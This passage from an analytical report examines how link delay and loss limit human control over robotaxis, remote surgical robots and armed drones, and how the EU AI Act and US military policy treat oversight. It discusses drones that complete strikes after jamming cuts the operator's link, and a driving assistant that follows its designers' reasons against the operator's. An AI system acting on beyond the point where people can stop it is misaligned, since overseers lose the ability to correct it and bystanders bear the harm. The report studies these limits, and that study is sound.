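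The veto test also applies to the agent's own mistake. Suppose the car starts 20 metres before the place where children cross, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and can brake at 5. After about 3.8 seconds, it can no longer stop in time. If the link takes 0.3 seconds and actuation takes 0.27, a person has about 3.2 seconds to notice the mistake and send a correction. Someone still watching might manage that, but Waymo's agents return to a general pool once a car has received advice and moved on, so there may be nobody watching.

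Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that a software release from August 2025 sometimes caused a car to classify itself as blocking the bus and therefore needing to move. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, about two months before the Austin case. The violations would have looked much the same to a bystander, but the software caused the autumn ones by itself, while a person's answer seems to have led to the one in January.

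The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The regulator will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA doesn't appear to have published how many of the later incidents involved an answer from remote staff. That number would help show whether the fault lies mainly in the software or in its exchanges with people.

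### Whether a car can recognize bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that even if its staff see outdated pictures, its cars won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The claim is too broad if the NTSB's account of the Austin case holds up, but it is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others.

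When a person suggests a path, the car can use its own sensors to check the path against its current surroundings. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. The car relied on its own detection, so in such a case it doesn't matter much if the person's picture is old.

An answer about what something means is much harder to check. A car requests help with whether a bus has active signals because its software can't reliably tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. A collision check might not help either, because traffic has to wait in case a child steps out from in front of the bus, and the road beside it can be completely clear until then.

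A short calculation shows why software that asks a person will usually accept the answer. Let p be the software's own estimate of the probability that the signals are active, and let e be the chance that the agent answers wrongly. After the agent says "No", the probability that the signals are active is

p × e / [p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)]

If the software estimates an 80% chance that the signals are active, and agents are wrong once in 100 answers, a "No" lowers that estimate to 4%. Even an estimate of 99% would fall to 50%, and software with a higher estimate than that would rarely need an agent's answer. Waymo hasn't said that its cars calculate this way, but any system that treats its staff as highly reliable will have similar difficulty overruling a wrong answer.

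Designers could make it harder for one wrong answer to release a car by asking a second agent whenever the first answer contradicts the software's estimate. If the two agents' errors were independent, a second "No" would lower the probability from 4% to about 0.04%. But both agents might misread the same dark or blurred picture, so the real gain would be smaller, and the car would have to wait longer. Designers could also let any answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence before it passes a school bus.

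Companies could measure how well their cars reject bad advice by giving the software deliberately wrong answers in simulation. If the software rejected 300 out of 300 wrong answers of one kind, its true failure rate for that kind would probably be below about 1%. Waymo says it tests before every software release whether its cars refuse unsafe paths, but its letter gives no results.

The company also had TÜV SÜD, a certification organization, audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. Part of the audit checked whether the work fitted the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit provides useful evidence about authority but much less about influence.

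### One person for many cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Most cars don't need help most of the time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips and drove about four million miles a week, which leaves about 106 seconds of agent time per trip, or just over ten seconds per mile. If an answer takes ten seconds, the agents could give at most about one per mile. The true number is probably much lower, because some agents handle collisions and other emergencies.

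An average like this hides what happens when many cars ask at the same time. A rough estimate of the longest wait is

number of requests × time per answer / number of agents

If 350 cars request help at once and 35 agents each take ten seconds per request, the last car waits 100 seconds for an answer. Some agents on duty may be unable to help, because Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type of question. A difference of a few hundred milliseconds in latency is irrelevant when waits are this long.

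On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed that this can happen. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the outage affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's account, as quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, says that a spike in requests caused a backlog and delayed some answers.

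Cars that stopped to wait for help then became a danger to others. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. An agent who deals with one car at a time may not be able to see which ones.

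Stopping to ask gives the person more time only while the car can safely stay where it is. If an ambulance is coming, a stationary car also has a veto window, which can close before anyone reads the request if the queue is long. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

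In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping self-driving vehicles out of the way of emergency services, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported.

Heavy demand could also make agents' answers worse. Waymo judges its agents on speed as well as accuracy. An agent switching from another car's problem has to understand a new scene within seconds, and a queue gives them a reason to hurry. Nobody has published figures on whether Waymo's agents make more mistakes when they are busy.

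Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio of agents to cars, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. That makes sense for an ordinary day, but the number of agents needed in a blackout depends on how many cars request help at once.

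## Remote surgery and armed drones: what the person decides when the link is slow or lost

A robotaxi that gets no answer from its staff can usually wait where it is, though it may block the road. A surgical robot can usually hold its instruments still until the link recovers or somebody beside the patient takes over. An armed drone can't wait in the last seconds before impact. We can compare surgery with drone strikes by asking what the person chooses, what the machine completes, and whether the person can still stop it.

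### Operations over thousands of kilometres

In remote surgery, a surgeon at a console watches a three-dimensional picture from inside the patient and moves hand controllers. The arms of a distant robot copy the movements. The surgeon chooses every cut and stitch. Surgeons first operated across the Atlantic in 2001, but the first randomized trial of remote surgery appeared only in 2026.

That trial, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to a remote surgeon or to one in the same hospital. Nine patients withdrew. The surgeons finished all 32 remote operations without handing over to anyone at the bedside. Of the 31 local operations, 30 counted as successes, and the other started three days late because equipment had crushed a cable.

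Even with no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. Wang and colleagues aimed to show only that remote surgery lowers the chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points. They excluded 309 of the 381 patients they screened, and every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. The result is good evidence for expert teams with dedicated cables but weaker evidence for anyone else.

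The table adds operations described in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026), and by Sun Yat-sen University.

| Surgeon and patient | Distance | Mean round-trip latency (ms) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing and four other Chinese cities, 2023–24 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 | 32 of 32 finished remotely |
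| Shanghai and Kuwait City, 2024–25 | 6,935 km | 167 | 5 of 5 finished remotely, no complications |
| Hamburg and Beijing, 2025 | About 12,000 km along the link | 125 | One 90-minute operation |
| Two hospitals in São Paulo, 2026 | 5 km | 12 | 4 of 5 finished remotely, 1 by the bedside surgeon |

Hospitals and news outlets have announced several other remote operations. In June 2025, a surgeon removed the prostate of a patient in Angola in a trial that began in the United States, according to the hospital group AdventHealth. Karlgren's *Kirurg opererade patient 2 400 kilometer bort* (2026) reports that a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 kilometres away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes an operation in Florida in October. On 20 November 2026, a doctor in Wuhan operated successfully on a patient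 in Athens, more than 8,000 kilometres away, according to 李 (2026), in *医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功*. Organizers have good reason to publicize successful operations, so these announcements provide little evidence of how often remote surgery fails.

Much of the delay on the longest routes is the time light takes to travel through glass fibre, at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The signal between Shanghai and Kuwait travelled 28,000 kilometres there and back, which accounts for 140 of the 167 milliseconds. A cable along the shortest route would reduce that travel time to about 70 milliseconds. At the same speed, a signal takes 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometres and 120 to go there and back, so the 125 milliseconds for the Hamburg operation is almost certainly a round-trip figure.

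These latencies are for the network and may leave out most of the delay from the equipment, as figures for cars often do. *AI solutions for overcoming delays in telesurgery and telementoring* (Li, Raison and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the picture took 92 to 95 milliseconds to get from camera to screen, although the network delay was only about 4 milliseconds. If the equipment in Kuwait was similar, the surgeon's whole loop took about a quarter of a second.

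Researchers disagree about how much delay a surgeon can tolerate. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, a delay of only 70 milliseconds slowed 34 people doing practice tasks. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, people experienced in robotic surgery still did at least as well as less experienced people with no delay. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, cite one study in which surgeons adapted to 150 milliseconds with little conscious effort, and another that put the practical limit at 320 milliseconds. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, ask whether clinical claims about latency are too optimistic, which is a reasonable question when a claim covers only network delay.

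### Scaling, filtering, blocking and pausing

Software can change a surgeon's movement before the instrument makes it. Motion scaling, the simplest change, multiplies the movement by a fixed number:

instrument movement = s × hand movement

With a scaling factor of 0.2, moving the hand 20 millimetres moves the instrument 4 millimetres. If a late picture leads the surgeon to move their hand 5 millimetres too far, the instrument overshoots by only 1 millimetre.

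Lim and colleagues had ten people without surgical experience move a pointer between targets, with scaling factors from 0.1 to 1 and delays of up to 0.75 seconds. When there was a delay, factors of 0.4 or less reduced errors. The lowest factors also slowed people down, except at the longest delay, probably because overshooting already took so much time at that delay.

The best factor varied from person to person. Jiang and Chua (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, therefore fitted it to each of 20 participants. They cite evidence that people experience a late response less as lateness than as a change in how far the instrument moves for a given hand movement, and so reach too far. Their correction is

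gain = average furthest reach without delay / average furthest reach with delay

Someone who reaches 10 millimetres without delay and 12.5 millimetres with it gets a gain of 0.8, which multiplies the usual scaling factor. Scaling improved some measures of performance by 20% to 25%, mostly at longer delays, but it helped less on a real surgical robot than in simulation. Fitting the gain to the individual improved accuracy only for some short movements, so one setting for everyone may work nearly as well.

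Scaling hardly affects what the surgeon decides, because the surgeon can keep moving until the instrument gets where they want it. Large, urgent movements are an exception. To pull an instrument back 30 millimetres at a scaling factor of 0.2, the surgeon has to move their hand 150 millimetres, perhaps in several strokes.

Software that picked the factor automatically would also make a choice about risk. Lim and colleagues rate performance with a score of this form:

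score = (1 − w) × speed − w × error

The best scaling factor tends to fall as w, the importance of avoiding errors, rises. A surgeon may want a different w for stopping a bleed quickly than for a careful dissection.

Tremor filtering removes the small, fast shaking that even a steady hand has, at roughly ten cycles per second. A simple filter averages the hand's position over the last tenth of a second, which cancels a tremor of exactly ten cycles per second. This doesn't change the surgeon's decision, because the tremor is involuntary, but it delays every deliberate movement by about 50 milliseconds, on top of the delay of the link.

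Heavier smoothing can add much more delay. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, built a sensor to record how surgeons move hand-held instruments. Its depth reading arrived 349 milliseconds late, and 93% of that delay came from smoothing. Li and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts the tremor instead, which could let software subtract it without waiting. Its developers tested it on an artificial model of blood vessels.

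A forbidden region is a volume, such as the space around an artery, that the software keeps the instrument out of. If the instrument is 2 millimetres from the boundary and the surgeon commands 5 millimetres towards it, the instrument moves 2. The software can override the surgeon, much like the steering software beside the parked vehicles. This could prevent an injury when a delayed picture leads the surgeon to move too far. But the region comes from a map, and soft organs shift when pulled or cut, so the boundary is in the wrong place if the artery has moved. The boundary could also keep the surgeon from reaching an artery that needs a clamp, unless the surgeon can switch it off.

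Automatic pausing stops the arms when the link fails or becomes too slow. The software controls when the arms stop but not where they cut, so the surgeon usually loses only time. The amount depends on the network. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports delays of a few seconds about every five minutes, perhaps because the connection switched between satellites. At that rate, a three-hour operation would have about 36 interruptions. After each one, the robot should discard any commands that arrive late, because the scene may have changed since the surgeon gave them.

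### Predicting movements over a satellite link

The clearest clinical use of AI to compensate for delay is in liver operations performed over a satellite link. SatNews' *Surgery via satellite* (2025) reported five operations on patients in Beijing, with surgeons in Lhasa, Dali and Sanya. The satellite was 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, so a signal had to travel at least 144,000 kilometres from surgeon to patient and back, which takes 0.48 seconds even at the speed of light.

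*Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy*, a news release from the publisher KeAi, gives the latency of the link between Lhasa and Beijing as 632 milliseconds, presumably for the round trip. A neural network's predictions helped keep the robot arm's error to about 0.32 millimetres, compared with more than 2 millimetres for conventional methods. If the satellite link failed, a 5G link took over within 280 milliseconds, and the newspaper Kashmir Reader adds that the arms went into a safe hold. *China*, a short news item from LatestLY, reports only 20 millilitres of blood loss and no complications in two operations.

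If the network predicts how the arm will respond to a command, it makes the arm follow the surgeon more faithfully, but if it predicts where the surgeon's hand will go next, the arm can continue a movement the surgeon has just stopped. A hand moving at 10 millimetres per second travels about 3 millimetres in half of the 632 milliseconds, which could matter a great deal if the surgeon stopped because a vein had come into view.

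The error figure also describes only the arm. Information about a bleeding vessel still has to cross the link, as it does with a predictive display. It is encouraging that two patients had no complications, but the surgeons' skill and the choice of patients may explain that result as well as the neural network does.

Most other work on AI and surgical delay is further from clinical use. Li and colleagues found twelve studies published up to October 2023, of which eight used only computer simulations and four used training models or dead tissue.

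### Robots that complete surgical steps

Some laboratory systems choose movements as well as correcting them. Li and colleagues describe a study in which short commands for standard manoeuvres replace detailed movement data in a peg training task. This is supervisory control applied to surgery, so it could suit a slow link.

*SRT-H* (Finn, 2025) describes a robot that works in a similar way without a surgeon. One model plans the operation in words, including corrections after mistakes, and another turns the words into movements. The robot completed a series of steps in gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested, with no human intervention. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31%. The organs were outside the body, where they don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

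Yee and colleagues moved from dead tissue to living animals. They recorded surgeons removing the appendix from each of four rabbits, trained a model on 849 of the recordings, and let it operate on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments, gave the model control, and pressed a key to indicate the next phase of the operation. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

The model completed the operation in three rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each. It also switched on the electric current that cuts and seals tissue, subject to five checks, including an operator interlock. In the fourth rabbit, the robot's controller stopped the arm before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

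The surgeon decided when to go from lifting the appendix to cutting it, while the model controlled the movements and the timing of the current. The researchers had originally planned to use a program they built to recognize the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time during the live operations. On this evidence, the model could make the movements well enough but couldn't reliably identify when to start them.

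The rabbit experiment had no remote link, but the veto test gives an idea of what adding one would change. Suppose the surgeon supervises over the Shanghai–Kuwait link and takes one second to react to a bad movement. At the controller's limit of 50 millimetres per second, the instrument could travel about 58 millimetres before the correction arrives, compared with 50 millimetres without the link. Instruments usually move much more slowly, but only checks running on the robot could catch a mistake at that speed.

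### The surgeon at the bedside

Remote operations also rely on a team beside the patient. In Kuwait, the team inserted the tubes through which the instruments enter the body, attached the robot and changed its instruments. A second experienced surgeon in the room had to approve the remote surgeon's request for control and could take control back immediately. Switching control between the two consoles took less than five seconds.

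Aldousari and colleagues had written down when the local surgeon should take over:

- the patient's circulation became unstable, or a complication occurred
- latency stayed above 300 milliseconds for more than five minutes
- the network failed and the picture or sound was lost
- someone suspected a cyberattack
- the robot developed a technical problem

Five minutes is a long time to operate with a poor link, but the remote surgeon can stop moving, and the other conditions apply immediately. During the first operation, latency rose above 300 milliseconds a few times, for a second or two each time. The system switched to a back-up connection, and the remote surgeon kept control.

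In São Paulo, Artifon and colleagues left the decision to the remote surgeon's judgement instead of setting a numerical limit. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, about chest operations between the same two hospitals, gives a fixed limit of 200 milliseconds. Latency never came near that limit, so neither approach was really tested. A surgeon can allow for what they are doing at that moment, since a delay matters more near a large artery. But they might not notice latency rising slowly, and a number on a monitor would help with that.

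The handover happened near the end of a prostate operation because a cable came loose on the patient's side, not because of latency. The network still worked, but the remote surgeon's commands no longer reached the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without complications.

The remote surgeon had no control during those minutes, but the operation remained under human control. This is a large advantage over remote driving, where the car is often empty. The need for someone on site who can finish the operation also limits what remote surgery can do for places that lack surgeons. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*, about a hysterectomy with surgeon and patient both in Europe, warns that the bedside team might also have to manage without talking to the surgeon. The sound was poor at times, so the two sides exchanged only essential instructions.

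### Why drones carry out parts of a mission alone

An armed drone has no crew on board to take over when its link is slow or broken, so either its software acts or no one does.

A slow link makes it hard for a remote pilot to land a drone. Suppose the drone's satellite link has the same 0.63-second delay as the one between Lhasa and Beijing. If the pilot's own delay is 0.2 seconds, the crossover model predicts that the pilot can correct only disturbances that take more than about 6.6 seconds per cycle. Gusts near the runway can be much shorter, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air while the pilot waits for a new picture. The United States Air Force has therefore had a crew near the runway land its Reaper drones over a direct radio link, while a distant crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite. An automatic landing system solves the problem by sensing and correcting disturbances on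 board the aircraft. The person still chooses the runway and the time, so the machine takes over little that most people would care about.

Jamming drowns the operator's signal in radio noise, so commands may not arrive at all. A drone that loses its link needs a plan, such as circling or flying home. People can choose that plan before take-off, as they do for a Mars rover, but they can't revise it while the link is down.

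In Ukraine, jamming has also shifted control of the final approach from the operator to software on the drone. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reports that operators still fly the drones by hand for most of the way, while neural networks recognize objects and steer the last part. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), citing an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, reports growing use of drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with the operator. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) adds that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and correct course under jamming.

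These news reports come from a war in which both sides have reason to exaggerate what their weapons can do. They are good evidence that such drones exist, but weak evidence of how often the drones hit the target the operator chose.

The operator's choice can also be much broader than a single object. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected a target by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn.

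| | Remote surgery | A drone that finishes a strike without a link |
|---|---|---|
| What the person chooses | Every cut and stitch | One object, or only limits within which the drone selects one |
| What the machine completes | Adjustments to each movement, and whole steps in animal tests | Recognizing the target and flying to it |
| Who can still stop it | The remote surgeon while the link works, and the bedside surgeon at any time | Nobody |

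### Approval before the link is lost

Suppose an operator sees a military truck on the screen, approves it as a target, and then loses the link. The drone flies on and hits the truck. Did a human control the strike?

There is a good case that a person decided on the strike, because the operator chose the truck and the strike would not have happened without the approval. For centuries, armies have also used weapons that nobody can recall once they are fired. A gunner can't stop a shell in the air, yet most people would say that the gunner decided what to fire at. The software may also steer the last stretch more accurately than a person watching a broken video feed, which could mean fewer people hurt by a near miss.

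The comparison with a shell is strongest when the drone has only a few seconds left to fly. Over a longer flight, the facts behind the approval can change. Civilians may walk up to the truck, or soldiers beside it may surrender. If changes like these happen at random, with an average of τ seconds between them, then

probability of a change within t seconds = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Suppose something relevant happens every two minutes on average, as it might on a busy street. The probability that the approval is out of date is then 4% after five seconds, 39% after one minute and 99% after ten minutes. These numbers are invented, and the probabilities would be much lower over an empty field, but in both cases the approval becomes less reliable as time passes.

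Unlike a shell, a drone that follows an object can also confuse one truck with another, because its software has to keep deciding whether it is still following the same object. If the truck goes behind a building and two similar trucks come out, the software, not the operator, picks which one to follow. When people approve only an area or a type of target, the software chooses every individual object.

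A continuing ability to abort would deal with many of these problems, because the operator could respond to the civilians or to the wrong truck. But over a link with a round trip of 0.63 seconds, an operator who needs one second to react can't respond to anything that happens in the last 1.6 seconds before impact, and the drone needs further time to turn away. The operator must also be watching and able to recognize the problem in the picture. An operator who watches six drones and trusts the software's labels might rarely abort. In that case, a person could have more influence over who gets hurt by carefully approving one truck five seconds before impact than by having a formal right to abort during the whole flight.

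Jamming also makes the right to abort unreliable. An opponent usually causes the link to fail, and won't time the failure to suit the operator. An operator who has full ability to abort in a test without jamming may have none in the conditions that the designers added the on-board software to handle.

If a person approves a strike on one identified object and the drone strikes within seconds, it seems fair to say that the person controls the choice of target. They don't control whether the strike should still go ahead after they approve it, and this matters more with every minute of flight. If they approve only an area, they control where the drone may strike, but the machine selects the target.

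### Whether stopping is safe

A lost link is much less dangerous if the machine can do something harmless until the link returns. In surgery, the instruments can usually just stop moving, because the patient is still under anaesthetic and the tissue stays mostly where it was.

But a pause isn't always harmless in surgery. To remove part of a kidney, surgeons usually clamp its artery, which cuts off the kidney's blood supply until they release the clamp. The artery was clamped for 22 and 25 minutes in the two kidney operations in Kuwait, and for a median of 16 minutes in the remote operations in the Chinese trial. If the link failed just after the surgeon closed the clamp and the robot held still, the kidney would slowly be damaged. If a vessel were bleeding, there would be even less time to act. A pause is safe at those moments mainly because someone at the bedside can take over within seconds.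 The same robot and link would be far more dangerous on a spacecraft or a battlefield with no second surgeon.

A drone can also have safe options for part of its flight. Far from the target, it may be able to circle or turn back while its battery or fuel lasts. Close to the target, it may not have time to turn away, and a drone that veers off with its explosives will come down somewhere else, possibly on people nobody had considered.

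Designers therefore have to choose in advance what the drone does when the link fails. If it breaks off the attack, the operator is in the loop until the end, because no strike happens without a working connection. If it continues, the operator is on the loop only while the link lasts and out of it afterwards. Breaking off is safer for bystanders, but it lets anyone with a good enough jammer stop the attack, so armies have a strong reason to prefer a drone that continues. Hospitals have no such conflict, since the surgeon, the bedside team and the patient all want the robot to stop when the link fails. Armies may still want a person in charge for most of the flight. Valle's article suggests that full autonomy is perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for military purposes.

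## What a claim of human control has to show

A manufacturer may claim that a human controls its drone whether the drone breaks off its attack or flies on when the link fails. Several laws and policies describe what that person must be able to do, but few address how much time the person has to do it.

### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Overseers must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate", and a delayed link affects most of them.

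| What the overseer must be able to do | Effect of a delayed link |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | The overseer sees each fault late |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | No direct effect |
| Interpret its output correctly | The output may describe a scene that has changed |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Possible only if the command arrives in time |
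| Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar | The command arrives late, or never if the link is down |

The article doesn't mention delay. Suppose a surgical robot starts to move an instrument the wrong way at 10 millimetres per second, and the surgeon needs one second to press the stop button. With the 167-millisecond round trip between Shanghai and Kuwait, the instrument travels about 12 millimetres before the command arrives, which could be far too much beside an artery. A regulator could reasonably hold that people can't "effectively" oversee a robot they can't stop in time. The article also requires oversight to match the risks and the context of use, which could include a slow link. But a manufacturer can't tell from the text how much delay is acceptable.

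For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. No similar requirement applies to a person who supervises a machine over a slow link.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The act excludes purely military systems and affects cars and ships mainly through separate EU rules, so of the systems described so far, a surgical robot is probably the most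 likely to fall directly under Article 14.

### US military policy

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* treats "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe the policy requires one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in the policy.

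Instead, the directive defines weapons by who selects the target. Just Security matches two of its categories to the more familiar terms.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the definition says the operator must be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | The operator | Nothing specific |
| Operator-supervised autonomous ("on the loop") | The weapon | Stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage |
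| Other autonomous | The weapon | Nothing specific |

A drone that hits the truck its operator approved is semi-autonomous, even if the link failed after the approval and nobody could have stopped the strike, while a drone that may attack any truck in an area is autonomous. An operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected target.

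The definition of an operator-supervised weapon nearly describes a veto window, because it requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Over a satellite link, the operator can't respond to anything that happens in the last second or two before impact, and can't intervene at all while an opponent jams the link.

Another clause in the directive helps with outdated approvals. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it has to break off once its time runs out. But the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could allow ten seconds or an hour.

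The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dealt with link failure more directly. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select new targets when communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The omission may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to select new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. The 2023 version also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures. A test of the operator's ability to abort should therefore include jamming.

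Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It isn't clear whether the department has issued the update. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision that shortens testing or limits operators' judgement.

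Congress may also put some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defense bill that repeats the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate's text doesn't explain what this judgment would look like.

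A bill text that Senator Coons's office (2026) published in June is more concrete, and would require operators to keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The 2023 directive already requires an ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions off. The bill would extend the deactivation requirement to illegal behaviour. Read strictly, it would rule out a drone that continues its attack after losing its link, but a looser reading would allow this as long as the operator could have stopped the drone while the link worked.

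### Rules for remote driving and ships

Germany has allowed remote driving in approved areas since 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial regulation. The regulation treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver. This makes it clearer who has a driver's legal duties, but it doesn't reduce the delay before the operator's corrections reach the brakes.

In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill on robotaxi companies' remote staff. The bill would set standards for latency and for the staff's location and qualifications, and would require companies to report on their remote operations. A latency standard would address delay more directly than anything in Article 14 or Directive 3000.09, but it would do little about slow answers unless it also limited how long a car waits for a person to respond.

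In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed on principles for its planned code on autonomous ships. Under these principles, every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but should have the means to intervene when necessary. In open water, a short delay need not prevent this. Two ships 6 kilometres apart and closing at 10 metres per second will meet in ten minutes. If one needs four minutes to turn clear, its master has six minutes to decide, so one second of satellite delay hardly matters. But losing the link for those six minutes would remove the master's chance to intervene.

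### Tracking and tracing

Terms such as "appropriate judgment" and "means to intervene" leave open what the person's control has to achieve. Another common phrase is "meaningful human control", which 42 states backed in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions, which George and colleagues also use:

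- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace responsibility for the behaviour to at least one person.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires this person to understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects, so naming someone on a form isn't enough.

Neither condition requires a person to steer. Suppose a team on Earth programs a rover to stop at any slope steeper than 20 degrees so it won't tip over. When the rover stops at a slope that nobody on Earth has seen yet, its behavior tracks the team's reasons. Responsibility is also easy to trace, since the team chose the limit and knew what it was for.

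A delayed system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. For example, a drone operator approves a strike on a truck just before jamming cuts the link. Civilians then walk up to the truck, and the operator would now call off the strike, but the drone flies on. Responsibility traces to the operator and commander because they understood the weapon and accepted this risk. The tracking condition fails because the drone's actions no longer match the operator's reasons.

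The opposite can also happen. Imagine a remotely driven car with automatic braking that compensates for a half-second delay. It brakes for pedestrians but not for plastic bags, as everyone involved wants. But the company bought the braking software from one supplier and the camera from another, and nobody has checked how they work together. The remote driver believes that every braking command is their own. The car's behaviour has so far tracked people's reasons well, but no one understands it well enough to answer for it properly.

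Delay also affects whose reasons a system can track. George and colleagues distinguish a driver's immediate reasons from the more distant reasons of people such as designers and regulators. As the delay grows, the system can respond less to what the operator wants at that moment and has to rely more on what people decided beforehand. This need not be a loss when the operator and the designers want the same thing. For example, both want a remotely driven car to avoid a child, and the designers' software can act sooner than the driver.

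The two conditions are less helpful when people's reasons conflict. The spaceship assistant that Kokkinis and colleagues tested steered away from the water because its designers had penalized time spent there. If the operator preferred a shortcut, the assistant tracked the designers' reasons and worked against the operator's. It could pass or fail the tracking condition, depending on whose reasons count. A claim that a system is under meaningful human control therefore has to specify whose reasons the system should track.

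### Measuring control in a partly automated car

In May 2026, George and colleagues reported an attempt to measure meaningful human control while people drive. They used four more practical properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, a member of the team, and others had earlier derived from tracking and tracing:

1. People have defined the conditions, including moral ones, in which the system may operate, and something keeps it within them.
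2. The people and the automation have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
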